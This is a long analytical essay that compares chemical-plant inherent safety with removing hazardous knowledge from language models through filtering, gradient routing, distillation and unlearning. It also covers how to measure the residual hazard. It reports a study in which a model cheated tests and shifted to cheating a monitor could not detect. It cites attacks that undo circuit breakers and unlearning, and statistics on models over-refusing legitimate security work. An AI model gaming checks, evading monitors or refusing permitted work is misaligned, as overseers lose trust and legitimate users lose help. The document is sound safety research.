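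Filtering doesn't directly train a model against a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with such training. They removed the 20% of the training text that was most medical and trained on the rest as usual. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

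| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

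The first row is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. The filtered model reached the target after 100,000 tokens, about the length of one novel, but it probably didn't learn medicine from so little text. The unfiltered model that set the target had trained on educational web pages, so training on medical papers gave the filtered model practice that the unfiltered one never had. The figure therefore reflects how quickly a model adapts to a kind of writing more than how quickly it learns the facts. Still, models trained with every method in the table reached the target, and even the most resistant needed only 0.01% as many tokens as the original training.

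In the last row, a model with suppression takes 20 times as long to catch up as one whose training data merely left out the documents. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain the difference, because the filtered model lacks it too. Training must have added some obstacle to learning, and Glarou and Jaggi leave open what it is. Their method may be best described as inherent safety with a passive barrier on top. That barrier deserves as much suspicion as any other, since a better technique for getting round it could make the factor of 20 much smaller.

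### When somebody supplies the material

A filtered model can also use hazardous information without any retraining if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered model did.

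Circuit breaking helped here. Models with circuit breakers mostly failed to pick the right answer even when the prompt contained it. Circuit breaking detects hazardous content, so it can respond to that content wherever it comes from, whereas filtering gives the model no such mechanism. However, no model in the study, including those with both defences, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstract.

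The comparison with a chemical plant becomes less accurate here, because a capability is not a stored substance. A language model may be more like a general-purpose chemical works, whose reactors can run many recipes. If the owner keeps a poisonous ingredient off the site, the works is inherently safe from leaks of it, but a visitor who brings the ingredient can still use the reactors. The reactors correspond to the model's general abilities to read and reason, which developers can't remove without making the model useless.

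How much of the hazard filtering removes therefore depends on which of the two 2024 definitions applies. Li and colleagues treated the hazard as dangerous knowledge, much of which filtering removes. Zou and colleagues had in mind the ability to produce harmful output, which filtering removes only for people who cannot supply the missing facts.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is true in their own test, where a single abstract contained the whole answer. It is less convincing for a task that requires finding dozens of papers, discarding the wrong ones and combining the rest into a procedure, since a capable model could do that work for somebody who can't. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to answer the question. Their developers stopped improving them once the unfiltered one reached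 about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and used the remaining compute for filtering experiments.

Filtering also suits some hazards better than others. Earlier studies removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on that text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the harm depends on precise knowledge. A model needs exact facts from a small set of documents to explain how to modify a virus, but it can be abusive without any specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Filtering is therefore not really an alternative to circuit breakers for much of the harmful output they are trained to stop.

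### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Filters that remove hazardous documents from training data also remove harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous documents only at a setting where more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A looser filter discards less harmless text, but the model learns from any hazardous documents the filter misses.

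One way round this is to let the model read the hazardous text but control which weights store the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way of choosing which weights each piece of training text may change. Suppose a sentence about viruses would normally raise an ordinary weight by 0.2 and a weight reserved for virology by 0.5. Routing sets the first change to zero, so only the reserved weight learns from the sentence. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the knowledge.

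Shilov and colleagues refined the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles had no label and updated all the weights.

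Unlabelled hazardous text does less damage than one might expect, because it mostly changes the reserved weights once they have begun to specialise. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

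The removal was also hard to reverse. Bringing biology ability back to its old level took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. Models trained on filtered data took 92 million with a strict filter and 85 million with a weak one. Reaching the same general ability took about 5% more computing.

Routing puts the hazardous ability in reserved weights, and removing them leaves a model that never learned to depend on them. A circuit-breaking adapter can also be removed, but because it is the defence, removing it leaves the hazard in place. For someone who downloads only the stripped model, routing is almost as good as filtering. But if the company that trained the model keeps the reserved weights, a thief who gets them has the full ability at once, without needing data or training.

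Some developers would want to keep the hazardous modules. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose that a company serve the complete model to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and a version without the hazardous modules to everyone else. Inside the company, safety then depends on correctly deciding whom to trust, which is a procedural control. They tested the approach on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in models with up to 5 billion weights, and found that removing a module closely matched filtering the training data. The gap between models with and without the hazardous material also widened as the models grew, as Rathi and Radford found too.

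Larger experiments have targeted a different problem, reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score by cheating. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of new weights, one of them removable, to a finished model with 8 billion weights. They gave the model arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or pass by tampering with the test. Whenever a monitor detected one kind of cheating, only the removable set learned from the attempt.

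When they instead penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model switched to a kind the monitor couldn't detect and cheated in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after they deleted the disposable weights. A related method also worked on a model with 32 billion weights. These results are good, but they concern a habit that a model picks up late in training, and don't show that developers could confine everything a model of that size learns about virology to weights they can delete.

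### Teaching a fresh model

Another way to keep a model from acquiring unwanted knowledge is to train a new model to imitate an unlearned one. Developers already use this process, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an experiment that separates a model's behavior from the knowledge it contains. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. They also trained a model with random weights to do the same.

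All three models now seemed equally poor at Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the blank one learned about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on it before. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division. So matching outputs do not show that a hazard has been removed from a language model, as Dolgova and colleagues also found with image models.

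In practice no ideal model exists to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied models unlearned with ordinary methods, including RMU. The copies relearned the removed material much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results were worse where the first unlearning had been poor.

Training a blank model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by imitation. Each weight is moved part of the way towards zero and given a little random noise:

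New weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, an old weight of 2.0 and a noise value of 0.5 give a new weight of 0.8 + 0.03, or 0.83. A larger α removes more of the old model and makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering on the language and arithmetic tasks with 60% to 80% as much computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

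The method worked less well when Lee and colleagues applied it to a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, using the WMDP material. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on the general MMLU exam fell by nearly 5%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a longer, more expensive repair.

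### New plants and existing ones

Filtering and routing shape a model while it learns, so neither can help a model that has already been trained. Chemical engineers face the same difficulty with plants. While designing a plant, they can choose a different reaction or a smaller tank at little cost. Once the plant is running, the same change may mean closing it for months, and the work can itself cause accidents. Few engineers would dispute that inherent safety is easiest to achieve at the design stage, but they disagree about how much of it to require in existing plants.

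In the United States, this has become a dispute about regulation. In March 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a chemical accident prevention rule that required some existing plants to analyse safer technologies. In February 2026 the agency proposed to keep that requirement only for new processes. The proposal was still not final in late September 2026, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

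The EPA argues that its rules should match the federal ones on workers' safety instead of duplicating them. It also wants to drop burdens where no specific data show that the standards have reduced, or would reduce, accidental releases. It expects the full set of changes to save companies roughly $235 million to $242 million a year.

Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the changes, counts more than 2,800 incidents since 2004 at the plants the programme covers. The incidents killed 113 people, and more than 20,000 were injured or sought medical treatment.

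Those figures show that existing plants are dangerous, but not that requiring companies to analyse alternatives would have prevented the accidents, since a company can do the analysis and change nothing. The EPA's point about missing data is not strong either, because the 2024 rule was less than two years old when the agency proposed to cut it back, which is too short a time to show an effect on accidents.

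There is also good evidence that existing plants can sometimes remove a hazard. Dow's engineers shrank the Portuguese phosgene plant's inventory when it was already operating. A rule that covered only new processes would not have made the plant's owners look for that change.

The argument for concentrating on the design stage is stronger for language models than for chemical plants. Dow's engineers could reduce the phosgene because they knew where it was, but nobody can yet find and remove everything a finished model has learned about virology. Distillation comes nearest, but it amounts to redoing most of the training. Developers also replace their models every year or so, while a refinery may run for fifty years, so a duty that applied only to new models would soon cover most of those in use. It would not cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which will keep whatever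 they learned.

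## Whether the risk moves elsewhere

A developer can make a model less dangerous without making people safer to the same degree, because some of the risk may move elsewhere. The fifth test, taken from the Homeland Security definition, is therefore to identify which hazard a change reduces, compared with what, and for whom.

### Smaller tanks and more trucks

A plant that installs a smaller storage tank has less of a chemical to leak. But the new tank may not hold a full rail car's load, so the plant may have to switch to trucks. According to the National Research Council, a rail car holds about ten truckloads, so a plant that received 10 rail cars a year would need about 100 truck deliveries.

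Total risk falls only if the risk removed at the plant exceeds the risk added on the road. Suppose a plant receives 900 tons a year, either in 10 rail cars of 90 tons or in 100 trucks of 9 tons, and every trip has the same small probability *p* of spilling the whole load. The expected spill is then 900*p* tons a year by either route. Switching to trucks would bring ten times as many spills, each a tenth of the size. But if a truck is three times as likely as a rail car to spill on each trip, the expected spill by road rises to 2,700*p* tons a year. The smaller tank then has to cut the expected spill at the plant by more than 1,800*p* tons a year for total risk to fall.

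A ton spilled on the road may also do more harm than a ton spilled at the plant. Plants often have detectors, and their staff know the few chemicals they handle. A truck can crash anywhere, and the public emergency crews who respond may know little about its cargo, because hundreds of chemicals might pass through their area.

People who face different dangers can also disagree about which option is safer. In *A New Spin on Safety*, Hendershot compares 90 tons of chlorine delivered in one rail car with the same amount in 90 one-ton cylinders. Residents a couple of miles away would prefer the cylinders, because even the complete failure of one probably wouldn't affect the town. The operators would prefer the rail car, because they would otherwise have to connect and disconnect 90 cylinders, and even a small leak could hurt them. Hendershot considers both groups right.

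Reducing one hazard can also make another worse. In Hendershot's example, a plant can run a nitration reaction in a 20-cubic-metre vessel or a half-cubic-metre one. The small vessel holds much less material that could burn or explode, but its contents change faster when something goes wrong. If the organic feed stops while nitric acid keeps flowing, the mixture becomes unstable in about three minutes. Engineers can calculate and compare these risks because both involve fires and explosions. But calculation can't settle how much cancer risk to accept from one material to avoid an explosion from another, which Hendershot calls a value judgment.

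Removing a capability from a language model could move the risk elsewhere in several ways. There is good evidence for some of these, but others are still conjecture.

### Users who go elsewhere

Someone who can't get an answer from an edited model can try a search engine or another model. If the developer filtered the training data, the user can also find the missing text and paste it into the prompt. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, argue that attackers can use tools without safety training, but they did not measure how many do, so how much risk moves elsewhere is conjecture.

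The comparison with trucks is imperfect because a smaller tank creates extra truck journeys, whereas the other model was available before the edit. If every would-be attacker switched to an equally capable model, the edit would neither prevent attacks nor make them more likely. Displacement makes things worse only if the substitute is more dangerous, for instance because nobody monitors its use.

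The risk could well move elsewhere. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had blocked accounts whose work could have supported biological weapons. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that the company had identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. Anthropic could see this activity because it ran the model, and it would not have seen it if those users had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

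The public is safer when an attacker gives up, but bears a new risk when the attacker moves somewhere less closely watched. Researchers could measure this displacement with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. They would give one group the edited model and another the original, let both use any other tool, and compare how many people in each group finished the task. If the same share finished in both groups, the edit would have stopped almost nobody.

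### What legitimate researchers lose

There is better evidence that safety measures can deny help to people with good reasons to ask for it. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means fixing a system's weaknesses before someone exploits them. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without such words.

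These figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. They also concern models trained to refuse, not models that had lost knowledge. A defender can reword a refused request, but rewording can't supply knowledge the model doesn't have. An autonomous agent may be unable to reword its request, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting that it has finished.

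In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) measured more directly how much unlearning impairs a model's answers to harmless questions. They asked the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B ordinary virology questions without answer choices. The original model got 34.3% right. After RMU it got 24.7%, and after another unlearning method, NPO, only 5.4%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the score to 21.7%, so RMU did slightly less damage than refusal training. Filtering the training text can do even less. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical words from it slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on more distant subjects.

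An edit gives the public some protection from misuse, but it also takes help away from biologists and security staff, which may make the people who depend on their work less safe. To decide whether the edit is worthwhile, researchers would have to compare how much it slows attackers with how much it slows defenders doing real work. A refusal rate is a poor substitute because it counts a refusal that delays a defender by ten seconds the same as one that may lead to the loss of a network.

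### Recognising misuse

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at recognising when someone wants to misuse it. Lee and colleagues designed a training method around this idea. They continued training a model on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then taught it to refuse hazardous questions, but to answer them when the marker was present. The company that runs the model never supplies the marker, so the model refuses the public's hazardous questions.

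They argue that a model can refuse more precisely if it knows what the answer would be. To measure precision, they used this score:

Refusal selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

Their model refused 30.1% of harmless open-ended virology questions and 87.9% of hazardous ones. Ordinary refusal training produced rates of 48.2% and 94.7%. Selectivity, which is one minus the ratio of the harmless rate to the hazardous rate, was 0.66 for their model and 0.49 for ordinary refusal training.

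They then varied how many of the marked examples had correct answers, from 30% to 100%, so that some models retained more hazardous knowledge than others. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more of it tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. This is decent evidence that retained knowledge helps make a model selective, though the correlation is only moderate.

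The unlearned models rarely refused. The RMU model refused 0.4% of the hazardous questions and answered 91.2% incorrectly. An incorrect answer can still contain something useful to an attacker, so Lee and colleagues had three AI judges look for details such as procedures and quantities. At least one judge found them in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers, compared with 45.0% for the original model and 3.5% for the refusal-trained one. RMU was therefore safer than no defence but less safe than refusal training, at least against users who ask directly and don't try to break the defence.

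Rathi and Radford found that missing knowledge can make refusal easier. They took models trained on data with medical content filtered out, then trained them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical words blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

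Their explanation is that a model can easily tell words it was trained on from words it was not, which helps it recognise medicine as a whole but not distinguish between parts of medicine. When they tested whether the models' internal activity could separate texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease, the filtered models did poorly.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A model without virology knowledge might learn to refuse every question about viruses, but it would probably be bad at telling a vaccine question from a weapons question. This is acceptable to a developer who wants to block the whole field, but it hurts people with harmless questions and anyone who relies on the same model to flag suspicious conversations. A company could avoid the monitoring problem by using a separate model with virology knowledge as its monitor. Neither study tested monitoring, so the worry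 about it is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two models that differ only in their knowledge of the subject and having both screen the same conversations for misuse.

### Toxic text

The best evidence that removal can backfire comes from research on toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model less likely to produce such text, but also worse at identifying it.

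Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this makes toxicity harder to control later. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text. To this they added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up from 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic and scored the results from 0 to 100.

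| | No toxic text in training | 10% toxic text in training |
|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic after every treatment in the table. Weak steering hardly affected its general ability to predict text, but strong steering reduced that ability more than it did in the clean model. The benefit of steering began to shrink when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data.

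Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in nearly the same internal direction as unrelated things. Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from the unrelated feature. If training on more examples of toxicity moved the unrelated feature to about (0.2, 0.98), the same push would move the activity only about 0.2 units away from that feature.

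Filtering therefore protects people who use the raw model, but can make things worse for users of the finished product and for groups targeted by abuse. Li and colleagues have shown this in small models. Repeating the experiment in a large model with current safety training would show whether the result still holds.

It probably doesn't apply to virology in the same way. Toxic remarks mostly use familiar words, so a model has to learn from examples how people use them to abuse others, whereas much hazardous knowledge has its own vocabulary. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models benefit from training on text about AI systems that face high-stakes decisions and choose well, but it still allows for filtering hazardous technical topics.

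### Misplaced confidence

A company that trusts an edit may also weaken its other safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that fragile measures risk "creating unjustified confidence" and lead to deployment decisions that the evidence doesn't support. If the company does weaken those safeguards, it saves money and its customers see fewer false alarms, but the public bears the risk that the edit fails.

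This fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how companies behave, and Ziosi and colleagues don't test it. An outside reviewer could use company records to compare similar models released with and without an edit, and check whether the edited ones had weaker filters, less monitoring or shorter testing.

### "Transfer only matters if the new risk is as large"

Defenders of removal can reply that most safety measures move some risk elsewhere, and that this is a reason to reject a measure only if the new risk is at least as large as the old. If an edit blocks ten attackers and six of them succeed with another tool, four have still been stopped.

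This is a good answer to the worry about displacement. Unless the substitute is more dangerous than the original, displacement can at most cancel the benefit of an edit, so anyone arguing against removal has to identify some other harm, usually the loss of help for researchers. If nearly all attackers switch tools and many researchers can't, because their employers restrict which systems they may use, the edit could do more harm than good.

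The reply is weaker for toxicity, because filtering out toxic text can increase the hazard it was meant to reduce. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a developer who planned to steer the finished model would have done better to leave some toxic text in the training data.

It also treats risk as a single total. The chlorine operators could fairly object to that, because their risk goes up even if the town's falls by more. And a transfer of risk that is better than doing nothing may not be worth accepting if another measure gives the same protection and burdens researchers less.

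### Deciding by user

One such measure is to keep the capability and control who can use it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface are recognised by human antibodies. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone trying to make a virus that evades immunity, and the question alone doesn't reveal which of them is asking.

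Wybitul proposes that a company sort a model's answers by subject and check whether the user has the credentials for that subject. Most questions would need no check. Users asking about advanced biology, chemical synthesis or cybersecurity would have to prove that they belong to a recognised institution, and the model would still refuse clearly harmful requests. Wybitul accepts that this would reduce privacy, give people unequal access and annoy users whose harmless questions trigger a check. Skilled researchers without an institution would presumably be affected most.

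Proof of authorisation has to come from outside the conversation, because anyone can type that they are authorised. The models in Campbell and colleagues' study seem to have treated such claims as suspicious. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded the first group to leave out the authorisation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

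Roland and colleagues' removable modules could enforce such a policy inside the model. With four modules, one training run yields 16 combinations of subjects. In their main comparison, training five separate filtered models would have taken five times as much training. The method also removed more knowledge than filtering did when half the training text had no label. Without its modules, the model was about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model was about as good as one 85% of the way through. But Roland and colleagues caution that closely overlapping subjects may not separate cleanly, and they have not tested the method on the largest models or checked whether later safety training would undo the separation.

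Checking credentials can confirm who someone is but not what they intend. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists had used its model Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. McPhillips reported that Anthropic called them "working scientists" and could not be certain whether they meant harm. They had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Checking where they worked might have made both harder, but it might still have let some of them through. Access control would probably keep out most casual attackers, but a company would still have to monitor its approved users.

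Access control is an add-on safeguard that works only while the company keeps the weights private. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to lock a model's abilities behind a password and notes that a few demonstrations can be enough to unlock those abilities. A company that wants to publish its weights could instead remove the hazardous modules first, as Roland and colleagues suggest.

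## Measuring the hazard instead of the failure rate

An engineer choosing between two chemical processes wants to know how hazardous each one is without alarms and relief valves. Engineers have built many indices to score this hazard but have struggled to agree on one. Researchers who want a single number for how dangerous a model is face some of the same problems.

### Scoring a chemical process

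The Dow Fire and Explosion Index ranks parts of a plant by how much damage a fire or explosion could do. An engineer scores the most hazardous material in each part for how readily it burns and reacts, then multiplies this score by a factor that rises with hazards such as high pressure, heat-producing reactions and large quantities of flammable material. The National Research Council pointed out that the index covers only fire and explosion. Dow has a separate index for toxic releases, and it designed neither index to measure inherent safety.

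In 1993 researchers at Loughborough University in England published one of the first indices made for that purpose, the prototype index of inherent safety. It adds up seven scores, four for the chemicals (inventory, flammability, explosiveness and toxicity) and three for the process (temperature, pressure and yield). Lawrence (1996), in *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes*, tested this approach on six ways of making methyl methacrylate, an ingredient of acrylic plastic. The index's rankings closely matched those of a panel of experts. This is decent evidence that the index reflects expert opinion, though six routes to one chemical make a narrow test. Lawrence also left open how the factors interact. Simply adding the scores can't account for the fact that high pressure presumably matters more when the material is toxic.

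The later Inherent Safety Index includes more factors, such as the heat of reactions, corrosion, unwanted reactions between chemicals, and the safety of the equipment. It also gives the factors different ranges, so toxicity can add up to 6 points, inventory 5, pressure 4 and corrosion 2. A lower total means an inherently safer process.

These ranges act as weights, and the weights can decide which process looks safer. Suppose two processes differ only in toxicity and pressure. The first uses a gas with a workplace exposure limit of 0.5 parts per million at ordinary pressure, so it scores 5 for toxicity and 0 for pressure. The second uses a vapour with a limit of 500 parts per million at about 100 times atmospheric pressure, so it scores 2 for toxicity and 3 for pressure. Both processes total 5. If the index counted toxicity double, the totals would be 10 and 7, and the second process would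 look safer. If it counted pressure double, the totals would be 5 and 8, and the first process would look safer.

In 2012 the National Research Council found no consensus on how to measure inherent safety. It warned that anyone who combines fire, toxicity, temperature and pressure into one figure has to decide how much each matters, and that the reasons for these choices are often unclear. Industry had mostly not adopted the academic indices, partly because they were complex and required subjective judgment.

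Later research does not seem to have settled the problem. Jafari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring inherent process safety indicators and approaches for their estimation*, criticised existing indices for considering too few aspects of safety. Park (2022) sorted 73 tools for the early stages of design into 22 that assess hazard, 33 that assess risk and 18 that also consider cost. Pu, Abdul Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Inherent safety concept based proactive risk reduction strategies*, reviewed the assessment tools again and concluded that researchers had not yet studied non-chemical hazards in much depth. Covering more aspects would make an index more complete, but it would also make the Council's objection harder to answer, because every new aspect needs a weight.

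Tests of language models have a small version of this problem, because researchers sometimes average a model's WMDP scores in biology and cybersecurity. Averaging counts ten points lost in either subject equally, which amounts to a judgment about how bioweapons compare with cyberattacks, so it is safer to report the two scores separately.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues relied heavily on this measure when they claimed that circuit breaking removes hazards. But *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measure only estimates how often a model produces harm on a fixed set of prompts. In engineering terms, it measures how often a safeguard fails under the attacks somebody thought to try.

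A capable model that refuses every harmful request in a test has an attack success rate of zero, and so does a tiny model that can barely write a sentence. The capable model may still be able to explain how to make a weapon, which the tiny model certainly can't do.

The failure rate can also change while the model stays the same. When Schwinn and Geisler strengthened an attack on the published circuit-breaking models, its success rate rose to 100%, but the weights, and therefore the hazard, had not changed. *N-GLARE* (2025), which proposes judging safety from a model's internal activity, similarly notes that the coverage of these tests depends on the number and variety of the testers' attack prompts.

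Averaging over attacks also understates the danger, because someone who wants a harmful answer will use the best attack available. Mistral-7B with circuit breakers complied more than twice as often under PAIR, the attack that worked best on it, as it did on average.

Estimates of the probability of a plant's worst accident have the same bias. According to the National Research Council, they tend to be too low because analysts often leave out human error and assume that safeguards fail independently. But one earthquake can break a pipe carrying a toxic chemical, the containment around it, and the flare and water curtain meant to deal with the leak.

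The Council added that such estimates can still be useful for comparing similar systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two plants have true failure probabilities of 5% and 4%, and the analysis underestimates each by 3 percentage points. The estimates will be 2% and 1%, so the difference between them is still correct. But if the analysis underestimates only the first plant's probability, the estimates will be 2% and 4%, and the more dangerous plant will look safer.

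Attack success rates are likewise a reasonable way to compare two versions of the same defence, but a poor way to compare circuit breaking with data filtering, because testers may have missed many attacks that would defeat circuit breaking but not filtering. The Council warned that underestimating how often add-on safeguards fail makes inherently safer designs look less worthwhile than they are. A developer who sees an attack success rate of 3.8% against circuit breaking could easily decide that filtering isn't worth the trouble.

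### Low scores on WMDP

A model can score close to 25% on WMDP, the result of guessing, and still have the knowledge being tested. Even so, a low score seems closer to a measure of the hazard than a failure rate is, because the questions test what a model knows and not whether it agrees to help.

The edit may have blocked the answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Łucki and colleagues restored an unlearned model's biology score without changing its weights, so the low score had come from the block. A score well below 25%, which is chance on a four-option test, is especially suspicious because avoiding the right answer usually requires some knowledge. However, the model may also just be choosing the same letter every time.

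Another possibility is that the edit has damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. LoKU+FILA had the best WMDP result, cutting accuracy by 58.9% of its original value. But it also cut accuracy on harmless questions about biology and computer security by 59.0%. On Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose about a thousandfold. RMU cut WMDP accuracy by less, 48.4%, but did not worsen the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. Researchers usually publish a general exam score beside the WMDP score, which would reveal a collapse this severe but is less likely to reveal damage confined to a few neighbouring subjects.

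The multiple-choice format can mismeasure knowledge too. A model can get many of the biology questions right just by choosing the longest answer, so some of the accuracy that unlearning removes may never have reflected knowledge. The format could also make a model look more ignorant than it is, because an edit might disrupt its ability to match an answer to a letter but leave it able to write the answer out. Ataee and Triantafillou note that the results of behavioural tests may depend on how the tester prompts the model. Asking for written answers removes the need to match letters, but then someone has to judge whether each answer is correct.

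### TRIAGE

Ataee and Triantafillou designed TRIAGE to show what an edit does inside a model. It starts from gradients, which describe how quickly the model's prediction error on a text changes when one weight changes. TRIAGE squares each weight's gradient and averages the result over many texts of one kind. This gives a list of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and TRIAGE compares the lists from before and after unlearning:

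Sensitivity shift = length of (old list − new list) / length of old list × 100%

Suppose a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of (3, 4) before unlearning and (3, 3.5) afterwards. The difference, (0, 0.5), has a length of 0.5, and the original (3, 4) has a length of 5, so the shift is 10%. A second measure makes the same comparison for curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as a weight moves.

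TRIAGE calculates the shift for hazardous text, for harmless text from the same fields, and for general text from Wikipedia. An ideal edit would change only how the model handles hazardous text. RMU came closest of the 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, but it still shifted harmless text from the same fields (6.04%) almost as much as hazardous text (7.05%). Its shift on Wikipedia text was 0.24%. DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, did much worse, with a shift of 7.60% on hazardous text and 17.82% on harmless text from the same fields. Three methods hardly changed the model, and four disturbed it broadly, including on Wikipedia text.

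These results depend on the model as well as the method. RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr-7B it disturbed the neighbouring harmless text at least as much as the hazardous text. A good result on one model therefore doesn't show that the method works in general.

It is also unclear how much the internal changes matter. DPO caused a large shift on harmless text in the field, but accuracy on harmless questions in those subjects fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much more each edit affected hazardous material than neighbouring harmless material, once by sensitivity and once by accuracy, and the two measures were essentially uncorrelated. The experiments do not show whether the sensitivities pick up changes with no practical effect or the questions miss damage that could appear later.

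Ataee and Triantafillou then tested whether the lost knowledge would come back. They retrained 11 of the edited models and measured the change in each one's WMDP accuracy. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for an adaptive variant of RMU.

Their other figures suggest that this was nearly all the accuracy the two methods had removed. The collapsed models lost 55% to 59% of their accuracy and ended at about 25%, so the original model must have scored roughly 56% to 61%. RMU's cut of 48.4% therefore removed 27 to 30 percentage points, and the adaptive variant removed 30 to 33.

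The models with larger sensitivity shifts on hazardous text tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 models. Three of the methods had barely changed the model, so they had removed almost nothing that could return. Much of the correlation probably comes from the contrast between these methods and the others. RMU was an exception to the trend, since it had a larger shift than its adaptive variant but regained less. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the size of a shift can predict how much knowledge will return, but better evidence that knowledge can remain after a large internal change.

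Regained accuracy can mislead too. Three of the badly damaged models regained almost nothing, about 0.01 at most, because they had broken down, as their large shifts on Wikipedia text show. Judged by regained accuracy alone, their edits might look like the most durable.

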